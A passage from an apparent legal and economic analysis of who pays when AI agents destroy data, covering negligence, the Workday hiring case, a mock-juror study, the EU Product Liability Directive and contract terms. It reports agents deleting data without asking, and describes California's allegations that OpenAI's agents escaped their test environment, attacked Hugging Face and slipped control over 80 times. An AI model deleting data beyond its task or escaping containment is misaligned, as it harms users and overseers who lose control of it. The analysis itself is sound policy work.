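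This argument is convincing for deleted data. After the PocketOS incident, any deployer should know that an agent with a powerful credential may destroy data, even if the deployer could not have predicted how. The argument is weaker for kinds of harm with no published precedent.

A foreseeable harm isn't enough to prove negligence either. Blycha and colleagues note that the law weighs the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm, which is close to the comparison in the opening section's formula. If a deployer left deletion rights in place when removing them would have blocked no work, it would have little basis for arguing that the precaution was too burdensome.

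A California lawsuit may test some of this on agents that took actions. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including one in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

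OpenAI was testing its own models, so the case may add little on how to divide a loss between a developer and a separate deployer. A ruling could still show what precautions a court expects from a company whose agents can attack other companies' systems. AB 316 may matter little here, because it covers harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff is the state, not Hugging Face.

### Workday as its customers' agent

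An injured person can also sue the developer first. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He alleges that the screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

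A federal court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it. In a July 2024 order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California allowed the revised complaint to proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of employers. The federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. Proskauer's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss* quotes her key finding that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage". At that stage, Lin had to assume that his factual allegations were true. She rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency.

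In this legal sense, the agent is Workday, not its software. Workday can owe duties and pay damages, so the main objections to treating software as an employee do not apply. But the theory relies on the wording of employment discrimination laws, and it would not help someone whose files an AI agent had deleted.

It also gives developers a reason to play down how much their products decide, because the more a customer delegates to the software, the more the developer looks like the customer's agent. Mobley's complaint quotes a promise on Workday's website to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In court, Workday now calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge.

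The Workday case is still undecided. In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). On 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse a class action that could cover millions of applicants, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

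Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of those people. It adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison could hurt the plaintiffs, but it is crude because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

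Employers that use such software may also be liable, which again raises the question of how to split the cost. Colorado has a rule for some of these cases. Nguyen and colleagues report that from January 2027, in state discrimination cases over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced, courts will divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame.

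### Where mock jurors put the AI's share of the blame

Even if defendants can't blame the AI, jurors may still do so. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign that blame when told the law doesn't allow it. They recruited 199 people in the United States online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant read two of four short invented cases and divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the developer, the deployer and the AI system. (The study calls the developer the "deployer" and the deployer the "user".) The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

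One case resembles the incidents in earlier sections. A shopkeeper manages a server shared with a restaurant owner and has ignored two emails recommending free backups. The restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix a slow website. The agent finds the server full, assumes that order data more than a week old is irrelevant, and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belonged to the shopkeeper, who loses $100,000.

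Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some of the fault in at least one case. In the data-loss case, 37% of responses assigned it some fault. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the developer separately.

Three participants happened to give identical first answers in a case about a leaked manuscript, then moved the AI's 15% in different ways:

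| | Victim | Developer | Deployer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant 1 | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant 3 | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In most US states, a victim's own share of the fault reduces the award. On a $100,000 loss, the victim could recover up to $90,000 under the first participant's answer, but only $75,000 under the third's.

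Nguyen and colleagues measure how often blame shifted in this way under two assumptions. If the developer should absorb the AI's whole share, some of it went to the victim or the deployer instead in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73%), and the victim received some in 40. If everyone's share should grow in proportion, as in the second participant's response, blame shifted in 26 of 95 responses (27%), and it reached the victim in 13.

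The 27% figure is probably the better guide. The higher figure counts a shift whenever the developer does not take on all of the AI's fault, but about a quarter of the 97 responses were to cases the researchers had written so that the developer did nothing to cause the harm. Even the lower figure may include some participants who changed their minds for other reasons, because the study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing about the AI's legal status. Real jurors also hear from lawyers and argue with each other before they decide.

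In the data-loss case, with the AI excluded, jurors gave the victim, a shopkeeper, an average of 41.2% of the blame, which would cut a $100,000 award to $58,800. A business that keeps no backups should probably expect a jury to hold that against it, no matter whose agent deletes the data.

In some states, a victim with half the fault recovers nothing, and in a few, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. The researchers explained a threshold rule like these to some participants and let them revise their answers while a calculator showed who would pay what. Only 10 of their 258 responses crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had not been told about one. Jurors who have shifted blame to a victim therefore seem unlikely to shift it back to save the award.

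Nguyen and colleagues propose that when a developer and a deployer are both careless, the victim should be able to collect the full award from either one. That would help when jurors shift the AI's blame to a deployer with no money, but not in the 23 responses where the blame moved only to the victim, because the victim's share of the blame reduces the award before anyone pays.

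## When the developer pays: the European Union's Product Liability Directive

Juries have to divide fault because a negligence claim depends on who was careless. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, an injured person can claim against a manufacturer without proving carelessness. They have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution may still have to pay.

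The Directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Agents released earlier stay under the old rules, but the Directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) treat an update that substantially modifies a product as a new release. Developers often replace the models in their agents, and some replacements may be substantial enough to bring an older agent under the new rules.

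### Agents as products

The Directive defines software as a product, and the recitals mention AI systems by name. This applies whether the program runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, and whether or not the user pays for it. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity. If a company builds an exempt model into an agent it sells, the company, not the model's makers, is liable for the model's defects.

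The Directive does not count information as a product, so it does not cover an e-book that gives bad advice. When an agent deletes a folder, that is plainly an act of the software rather than information. A chatbot's wrong answer about a bereavement fare is closer to bad advice, and courts will have to decide how to treat it.

A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, including for its own use, or puts its name on one that somebody else made. A bank that offers customers an agent under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) makes the same point about companies that resell agents. The company that supplied the model may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component, and the injured person can then claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's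 authorised representative. A deployer that only buys and uses an agent is not a manufacturer, so nobody can claim against it under the Directive.

### Which losses count

Only people can claim compensation, not companies. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data. Property is excluded only if its owner uses it exclusively for work, but the recitals exclude data with any professional use, to avoid too many lawsuits.

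| Loss caused by a defective agent | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| It deletes private photographs | Yes |
| It ruins a laptop used for both home and work | Yes |
| It deletes a file used for both home and work | No |
| It deletes a company's customer records | No |
| It sends €2,000 to the wrong account | No |
| It publishes private messages | No, though data protection law may apply |

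The €2,000 is a pure financial loss: someone is poorer although nothing they own has been damaged. The directive does cover financial losses that follow from covered damage, such as the income an injured person can't earn. Customers may struggle to recover pure financial losses from anyone else. ActuIA reports that the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their banking credentials would bear any resulting losses.

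### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court applies the expectations of the public at large and considers all the circumstances, including the product's design, its instructions, how people can be expected to use it and the other products it will probably connect to.

Broad default permissions could well be a defect under this test. If an agent sold for tidying photographs can delete anything on the disk by default, a narrower default would have blocked almost no useful work. The argument is harder for a coding agent, because programmers expect it to delete files. The Directive doesn't mention permissions, and no court has yet applied it to an agent.

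Weak warnings could contribute to a finding of defect, since a product's instructions are among the circumstances considered in judging whether it is defective. But strong warnings may not prevent such a finding. According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. If a developer relied on approval prompts, a claimant could cite Anthropic's study, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands, as evidence that inattention is foreseeable. The developer would have a better defence if the user had turned off all the checks through a setting with "dangerously" in its name.

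If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, the directive requires courts to take into account any failure to do so. Cursor's "Destructive Guardrails" and Anthropic's auto mode seem to be such products. But a smoke alarm that misses an unusual fire isn't necessarily defective, and a check that stops 89% of dangerous commands might be as good as the public can expect, especially if the developer publishes the figure.

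A developer can't avoid liability by arguing that its agent was unpredictable. The recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

Occasional failures are harder to classify. When one glass bottle in a million explodes, something is usually wrong with that bottle. An agent's customers all use the same model, which may delete the wrong folder once in 100,000 tasks even though every copy is identical. A court could treat each deletion as a malfunction, or it could ask whether 1 in 100,000 is an acceptable rate. The first approach makes developers pay for nearly every destructive error. The second requires the court to choose an acceptable rate and measure the agent's actual rate, which even developers find difficult. The Directive does not settle this, but its rules on proof favour the first approach.

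### Help with proof

A person whose files have vanished usually can't show what went wrong inside a model. The Directive helps in several stages:

1. If the claimant has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs, while protecting trade secrets.
2. The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
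3. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions. According to the recitals, claimants in a case about AI do not have to explain how the system works to show that proof is too difficult. One successful claim could also help many others, because a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective. Treating all copies of one model version as a series would be natural, although the recital was probably written for physical goods.

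### Updates and continued control

The maker of a toaster can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the toaster. A software developer usually can't, because the product stays within the developer's control for as long as the developer can supply updates. The developer is liable for defects that result from its updates or from the lack of a safety update, although the Directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates. A court can reduce the award if the user negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

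Developers also have a "development risk" defence, which applies if they prove that the most advanced knowledge available while they controlled the product would not have revealed the defect. If a developer keeps updating an agent, that period of control lasts until the harm occurs. OpenAI might plausibly have used this defence against the first person to lose a home folder to GPT-5.6, but not against anyone who lost one after it had confirmed the fault.

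A company becomes the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

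A company that retrained a customer service model to operate heating systems would probably meet this test. A company that gave an ordinary agent an administrator's password probably would not, because choosing permissions is part of using an agent. Connecting a new tool might or might not meet it. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, so a developer whose agent accepts any tool is not automatically liable for a defective tool that a deployer adds.

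### When the deployer granted too much access

Suppose a property manager uses an agent to read a building's meters but also gives it full control of the heating. The agent is defective and turns the heating off in January, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins a tenant's furniture. The damage would not have happened if the manager had given the agent access only to the meters.

The developer still owes the tenant the full amount. Under the Directive, a third party's act does not reduce what a manufacturer owes for damage that a defect also caused. The developer can try to recover some of the money from the property manager afterwards, if national law allows it.

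If the manager's own furniture had been in the building, the court could have reduced the manager's award, perhaps to nothing, because the Directive allows reductions for the injured person's own fault. Granting an agent overly broad permissions can therefore reduce the compensation owed to the person who granted them, but not the compensation owed to anyone else.

The developer might also argue that the agent was not defective, because it was as safe as people could expect and only the manager's absurd choice made it dangerous. That argument is weaker if it is foreseeable that deployers will grant agents excessive permissions, and Microsoft and AWS have both warned that deployers often do.

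### Family photographs and customer records

Consider a father in Munich who pays for an agent that organises files. He asks it to remove duplicate photographs, and it deletes 12,000 family pictures, many of which have no duplicate. A data recovery firm charges him €900 and restores most of them.

He has a good claim against the company that sold him the agent. The data was private. Deleting unique pictures when asked to remove duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. He can recover the €900 even if the company's terms limit its liability to the price of a subscription, because such terms have no effect against an injured person. He may get very little for the pictures that nobody could restore, because they have no market value and compensation for distress depends on national law. The company might also argue that he was at fault for keeping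 no backup. With a complete free backup, he would have had no financial loss to claim. If he also worked as a photographer and used some of the pictures in his advertising, he could not claim for those.

A furniture retailer whose agent deletes 40,000 customer records might spend €60,000 on rebuilding them and lose €100,000 in sales. It would recover nothing under the Directive, because it is a company and it used the data for business. A sole trader is a person, but would also recover nothing because the data was used for business. Customers whose sofas arrive late would have no claim either, because they have suffered only inconvenience or a financial loss.

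The retailer has to rely on its contract with the developer or on national negligence law, both of which the Directive leaves in place. By contrast, if a clinic's agent deleted a record of a patient's allergy and the patient then had a severe reaction to a drug, the patient could claim for the injury under the Directive, though the clinic could not claim for the record.

Most of the losses described in earlier sections would have fallen outside the Directive even if they had happened in the EU. PocketOS lost business data, and AWS customers lost the use of a billing tool. The Directive might have covered the loss of some of the files on Matt Shumer's Mac.

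### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The father's claim also depends on Germany having put the directive into national law, which every member state must do by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

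Germany's parliament passed its law implementing the Directive in October, according to a press statement, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) describes progress in central, eastern and south-eastern Europe as uneven. At least four states have adopted their laws, and several will probably be late. Where a state is late, a consumer generally can't sue a developer under the Directive itself, because directives bind governments, not private companies. National courts must still interpret existing law to fit the Directive where they can.

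Member states may make the rules stricter or looser only where the Directive allows it. For example, they can vary the development risk defence, which Finland will continue to exclude and Germany will mostly keep. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts seem to make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult, which may conflict with the Directive.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU rules. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made it easier to link that fault to the harm. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced what an AI system did, the court could have presumed the causal link. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about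 high-risk AI systems.

The proposal might have helped the furniture retailer, because it covered claims by companies as well as individuals, against deployers as well as developers. The retailer would still have had to prove that someone was careless and that national law allowed compensation for this kind of loss.

Some politicians want the proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, saying, "We call it cheap, dangerous junk". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act. But the AI Act mainly sets safety duties and fines, and it gives an injured person no right to compensation.

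### Is software a product in American law?

American courts have traditionally applied strict product liability to physical goods, and they disagree about whether to extend it to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The EU draws a similar line between software and information. The ruling came early in the case and does not bind other courts.

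Florida is making a related argument. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's June lawsuit over ChatGPT includes claims of strict liability and negligence. Even if Florida wins, American product liability law would probably not help the furniture retailer much, because courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law.

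The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question for AI by classifying AI systems as products. It would let injured people sue developers in federal court, for example over an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. A deployer that substantially modified a system could also be liable. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee. It has apparently not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

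### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit over the July break-in at Hugging Face concerns agents that OpenAI was running itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with models it knew to be dangerous, that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped their test environment, and that it misled the public about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

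OpenAI disputes the state's decision to single it out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI has no customer to blame for granting too much access. But the suit won't decide whether an AI model is a product, because California is relying on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the orders and the profits probably matter more. (A court could count many more violations, for instance by counting misleading statements separately.)

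The EU Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company. It could in principle cover people harmed by an experimental agent, since it applies to products that a company develops for its own use and first puts into service in the EU.

### Arguments for and against making developers pay

The main argument for developer liability is that the developer can do most to reduce destructive errors. It can retrain the model or change the defaults for every customer at once, and it sees failures across thousands of deployments, while an injured person may have seen only one. Strict liability also rewards precautions that a court would never have thought to require. Suppose a $1 million change in training would prevent $3 million of harm. A developer liable only for negligence could skip the change if no expert witness was likely to know that it existed. Under strict liability,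 the developer would have to pay for the harm, so making the change would save it $2 million.

One argument against making developers liable is that they can't foresee how customers will use a general-purpose agent. The same product may write shopping lists for one customer and manage stock for a pharmacy, and the developer doesn't know whether either keeps backups. The Directive partly addresses this by limiting liability to defects and considering only reasonably foreseeable uses. But if courts treat nearly every destructive error as a malfunction, limiting liability to defects will not protect developers much.

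Strict liability could also raise prices unevenly. In the opening section's example, a destructive error cost $500,000, or $50,000 with good backups. If 1 task in 50,000 led to such an error, a developer that had to cover every loss would need to charge an extra $10 per task for customers without backups and $1 for customers with them. If it couldn't tell them apart and had equal numbers of each, it would charge everyone an extra $5.50. Customers with backups would then be paying for the losses of customers without them, and nobody would save money by making a backup.

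A developer might instead remove a risky feature, such as deleting files, or not sell the agent in Europe. Users would then lose the work that the feature or agent could have done. Manufacturers have sold physical goods in Europe under strict liability for about four decades, so the rule evidently does not stop ordinary trade. It might still discourage a small company from selling a new product whose error rate nobody knows.

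These objections are strongest for business losses, which can be enormous and depend heavily on how the deployer set things up. The Directive excludes those losses, which avoids most of the problem but also removes most of the incentive that liability would give developers to make agents more reliable. If an agent destroyed €10 million of business data and €200,000 of private data in a year, its developer would be liable under the Directive for at most about 2% of the damage. Business customers would get almost all the savings from a more reliable agent. The developer would share in those savings only if customers were willing to pay more for reliability or had a contract that made the developer cover their losses.

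## Dividing the loss between developers and deployers

California's AB 316 removes one defence but does not divide the loss, and the EU Directive excludes business data, which agents have destroyed in many of the cases so far. Negligence law and contracts therefore determine how the loss is shared when an agent deletes a company's records, between the company, the agent's developer and the firm that stored the data. Most proposals for dividing the loss start from who could have prevented the harm.

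### Responsibility for preventable harm

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, approach the question through a dispute over access, such as when a shopper wants an agent to use her account with an online shop and the shop wants to keep agents out. They propose certified delegation, under which the shop can't refuse a certified agent merely because a program is operating the account. The agent must act only on the user's authorisation, keep reliable logs, respect limits on its traffic and stop when the user withdraws permission. The shop may block an agent that breaks these conditions.

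Zhang and Xu would hold each party responsible for the risks that it is best placed to prevent, monitor or control:

| Party | Main failures it would answer for |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Acting outside the authorised scope, privacy breaches by the agent, missing logs, misleading claims of compliance |
| Host platform | Arbitrarily excluding certified agents, rejecting valid credentials, careless login or interface security |
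| Account holder | Intentionally authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review, failing to update standards after a known risk |

The account holder's row lists only deliberate conduct. It leaves out the deployer that carelessly gives its agent an administrator's password, although that case belongs there by Zhang and Xu's own principle, since the deployer chooses the permissions. The omission makes more sense for a shopper with one account than for a company that grants access to its own systems.

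Who bears the loss also depends heavily on what "authorised scope" means. The PocketOS agent stayed within its scope if that means whatever the credential allows, but went far outside it if it means the task. Zhang and Xu want users to authorise each task separately, which favours the task-based reading and would put most of the responsibility for such cases on the agent provider.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) warns that if blame were the main test, the companies involved could use the agent's autonomy as an excuse. He suggests asking how well each company could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to remedy it. A company is better able to prevent harm if it has information about the agent, such as safety test results, and can change how the agent is built or run.

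Kolt's two tests can point to different companies. Suppose a three-person firm bought an agent from a developer worth billions and gave the agent deletion rights it did not need. The firm could have prevented the loss most easily, but the developer can most easily pay for it. Making the developer pay compensates the victim but gives the next small firm less reason to check its agent's permissions. If the small firm is held liable instead and has no money, the victim gains little.

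In a report on managing agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide the work of least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) among three kinds of company. Agent developers should tie permissions to the current task and build in checks that run before the agent uses a tool. Deployers should fit those limits to their own systems, decide which actions need fresh approval and avoid giving the agent excessive access to the machine it runs on. Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

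These are recommendations, not liability rules, though a court deciding what a careful company would have done might well consult them. They also give developers and hosts a large role in narrowing permissions, which is consistent with PocketOS's trouble with Railway's tokens.

### Harm that two parties can prevent

Economists who study accident law usually try to minimise the cost of precautions plus the expected cost of the remaining harm. On this view, a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents is wasteful, however much safer it makes people.

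Suppose that a company's agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss, so the expected loss is $50,000. The developer can reduce the chance to 2% by spending $10,000 on reliability. The deployer can reduce the loss to $50,000 by narrowing the agent's access, at a cost of $5,000 a year. The first column of figures shows the total expected cost of each combination, and the other two change one assumption each:

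| Who takes care | Basic example | Narrow access costs $25,000 | Reliability costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Developer only | $20,000 | $20,000 | $11,000 |
| Deployer only | **$10,000** | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Both | $16,000 | $36,000 | **$7,000** |

(In the middle column, the cheapest result is developer care alone, at $20,000.)

In the basic example, only the deployer should act. Once it has narrowed the agent's access, the expected loss falls to $5,000, and spending $10,000 on reliability would save only $4,000. If narrow access blocks so much useful work that it costs $25,000, developer care becomes the cheapest option.

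The last column reflects the developer's ability to spread its costs across deployers. A $1 million improvement to a model costs $10,000 per deployer if 100 companies use the model and $1,000 if 1,000 do. In this example, both parties should take care once reliability costs less than $4,000 per deployer. The more companies use a model, the stronger the case for making it more reliable, even if they have all set sensible permissions.

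Lawyers and economists sometimes look for the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, and make that party bear the whole loss. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, cautions that this works only where one party's care is enough. He thinks that in most real situations both parties should take at least a little care.

### Liability on one party alone

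If the deployer bears every loss, it narrows access in all three versions of the example, and liability gives the developer no reason to spend on reliability. The "deployer only" row shows the total costs. This is the best possible result in the basic example, but it costs $10,000 more than the best result when narrow access costs $25,000, and $3,000 more when reliability is cheap.

If the developer has to compensate every loss in full, the deployer gains nothing by narrowing access, so the costs are those in the "developer only" row. The basic example then costs $20,000, twice as much as it needs to. (Compensation is seldom complete in practice, so a deployer would usually keep some reason to be careful.)

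Shavell credits Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973) with the first formal proof that some ordinary legal rules, including negligence, can lead both parties to take the right amount of care. Under negligence, when reliability costs $1,000, a court would expect the developer to pay for it, and the developer does so to avoid liability. The deployer bears the remaining losses, so it narrows access, giving up $5,000 of work to reduce its expected loss from $10,000 to $1,000. The reliability spending, lost work and remaining expected loss total $7,000.

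Strict liability can achieve the same result if the developer doesn't have to pay when the deployer was careless. The deployer then narrows access to keep its right to compensation, and the developer improves the agent to reduce what it pays.

Brown's result requires courts to set the right standard of care, which is difficult. In the basic example, a court might find the developer negligent because it could have prevented $40,000 of expected harm by spending $10,000. A developer that expected this verdict would spend the money before selling the agent. The deployer would still narrow access to limit its own losses, and the total would be $16,000. To avoid that outcome, the court would need to know what the deployer could have done and how much useful work it would have lost.

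*A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* (Feldman and Frost, 1998) shows the same problem in a model where either party can prevent an accident completely. The accident has an expected cost of $100, and the defendant could prevent it for $30 or the victim for $25. A court that only compares the defendant's $30 with the $100 would find the defendant negligent, so the defendant would spend the $30 and the victim would do nothing. Looking only at the victim's cost fails when the defendant could have prevented the accident for less, so the rules that work in every case compare both costs.

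Even a perfect standard of care does not control how much people use agents. Shavell (1980) proved in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that no rule based only on care and harm can always lead both sides to the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. For example, if developers compensated every deployer who set sensible permissions, deployers would have no reason to keep agents away from jobs where the remaining risk outweighs the time saved.

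### What a contract can repair

Contracts can correct a poor liability rule if the companies can bargain cheaply. Feldman and Frost note that payments between the parties would produce the efficient result under any of the rules they study, an idea they trace to the economist Ronald Coase.

Suppose that the deployer bears every loss and expects to lose $30,000 a year with broad access. Narrowing access would cost it $25,000. It could instead keep broad access and pay the developer $15,000 to make the agent more reliable, which would give the developer a profit of $5,000. The deployer would still expect to lose $10,000, so its total cost would be $25,000.

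In the basic example, a developer that must pay for every loss could offer an $8,000 discount to a deployer that narrows access. The deployer would lose $5,000 of work but still gain $3,000 overall. The developer's expected cost, including the discount and compensation, would fall from $20,000 to $13,000.

Each buyer needs to know that it got what it paid for. A developer can ask to see a customer's permission settings, but for the reasons given in the section on measuring reliability, a deployer can't easily find out whether the chance of a destructive error has fallen from 10% to 2%.

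Shavell's 1980 article describes diners who know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but can't tell which restaurants are safer. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so restaurants take too little care. Deployers seem to be in much the same position as the diners. They may have read about agents deleting databases, but they have no good way to compare how often different developers' agents do it.

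A warranty helps because the developer loses money if its agent is less reliable than promised. Shavell gives the example of a commercial freezer whose warranty covers the motor but not the coolant system. This gives the manufacturer a reason to build a better motor and the buyer a reason to maintain the coolant.

A developer could similarly promise to pay up to $50,000 for a destructive error if the deployer had narrowed the agent's access. If making the agent more reliable costs $1,000 a year per deployer, this warranty would cost the developer $2,000 a year, including $1,000 in expected claims. A deployer that paid $2,500 for the warranty would have a total cost of $7,500, including the $5,000 cost of narrow access. Without the warranty, it would expect to lose $10,000.

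Bargaining between a developer and a deployer doesn't protect people outside the contract, such as the drivers in the PocketOS case. If those people bear part of a loss they can't recover from anyone, the developer and deployer can both save money by agreeing to take less care.

### Caps, exclusions and indemnities

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer business customers no comparable warranty. They cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude claims for lost profits, revenue and data. These limits apply to negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows, even if the loss was foreseeable. Anthropic supplies the service "as is". The customer has to decide whether a person should review the output and is responsible for all activity under its account.

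A customer that had paid $6,000 in fees and lost a $500,000 database could recover at most 1.2% of the loss, and might recover nothing because the terms exclude data losses. The terms also give Anthropic almost no financial reason to prevent the loss. Cutting the yearly chance of the loss from 10% to 2% would reduce Anthropic's expected payment to the customer by at most $480 a year.

The limit is lower still for features that a company releases for testing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability for beta and preview services at $1,000 or the previous year's fees, whichever is less. Anthropic warns that such services may not be suitable for production use.

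Anthropic does accept one large risk. If someone sues a paying customer and alleges that Claude or its output infringes intellectual property, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any award. This promise to cover another party's liability, called an indemnity, is not subject to the cap. It has exceptions, such as claims arising from the customer's own changes to the output. In return, the customer gives Anthropic an uncapped indemnity against outsiders' claims over data the customer supplied or use that broke certain Anthropic rules.

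Anthropic chose the training data and customers can't inspect it, so it makes sense for Anthropic to bear the intellectual property risk. Customers can't inspect a model's reliability either, but the size of a data loss depends on the deployer's permissions and backups, which Anthropic doesn't control. That is a good reason to cap Anthropic's liability, but a weaker reason to refuse to pay for lost data at all. A fixed payment for each destructive error would also limit Anthropic's exposure, and give it more reason to prevent such errors.

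Shavell's freezer example helps explain why developers resist broader liability. A business that buys a freezer knows how much food it keeps inside, and a court would struggle to determine how well the business maintained the freezer. If the buyer also understands the risk of a breakdown, Shavell thinks negligence is the better rule. He reaches the opposite conclusion for a hypothetical case in which microwave ovens may emit harmful radiation, because users can neither judge the danger nor do much about it. An AI agent's deployer decides how much is at stake, as the freezer's owner does, but can't judge the risk of failure much better than the microwave's user can.

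Anthropic's terms allow signed amendments, so a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small one will probably have to accept the standard terms or choose another supplier.

### Insurance and bonds

Liability and warranties are worth little if the company that owes the money can't pay. Suppose an agent company has $1 million in assets, and a faulty update destroys 20 customers' databases worth $500,000 each. The company owes $10 million, so its customers recover a tenth of their losses at best. It also had too little reason to test the update, because it could never lose more than $1 million. Zhang and Xu suggest requiring providers of high-risk agents to carry insurance or post a bond (money set aside for claims) before certification.

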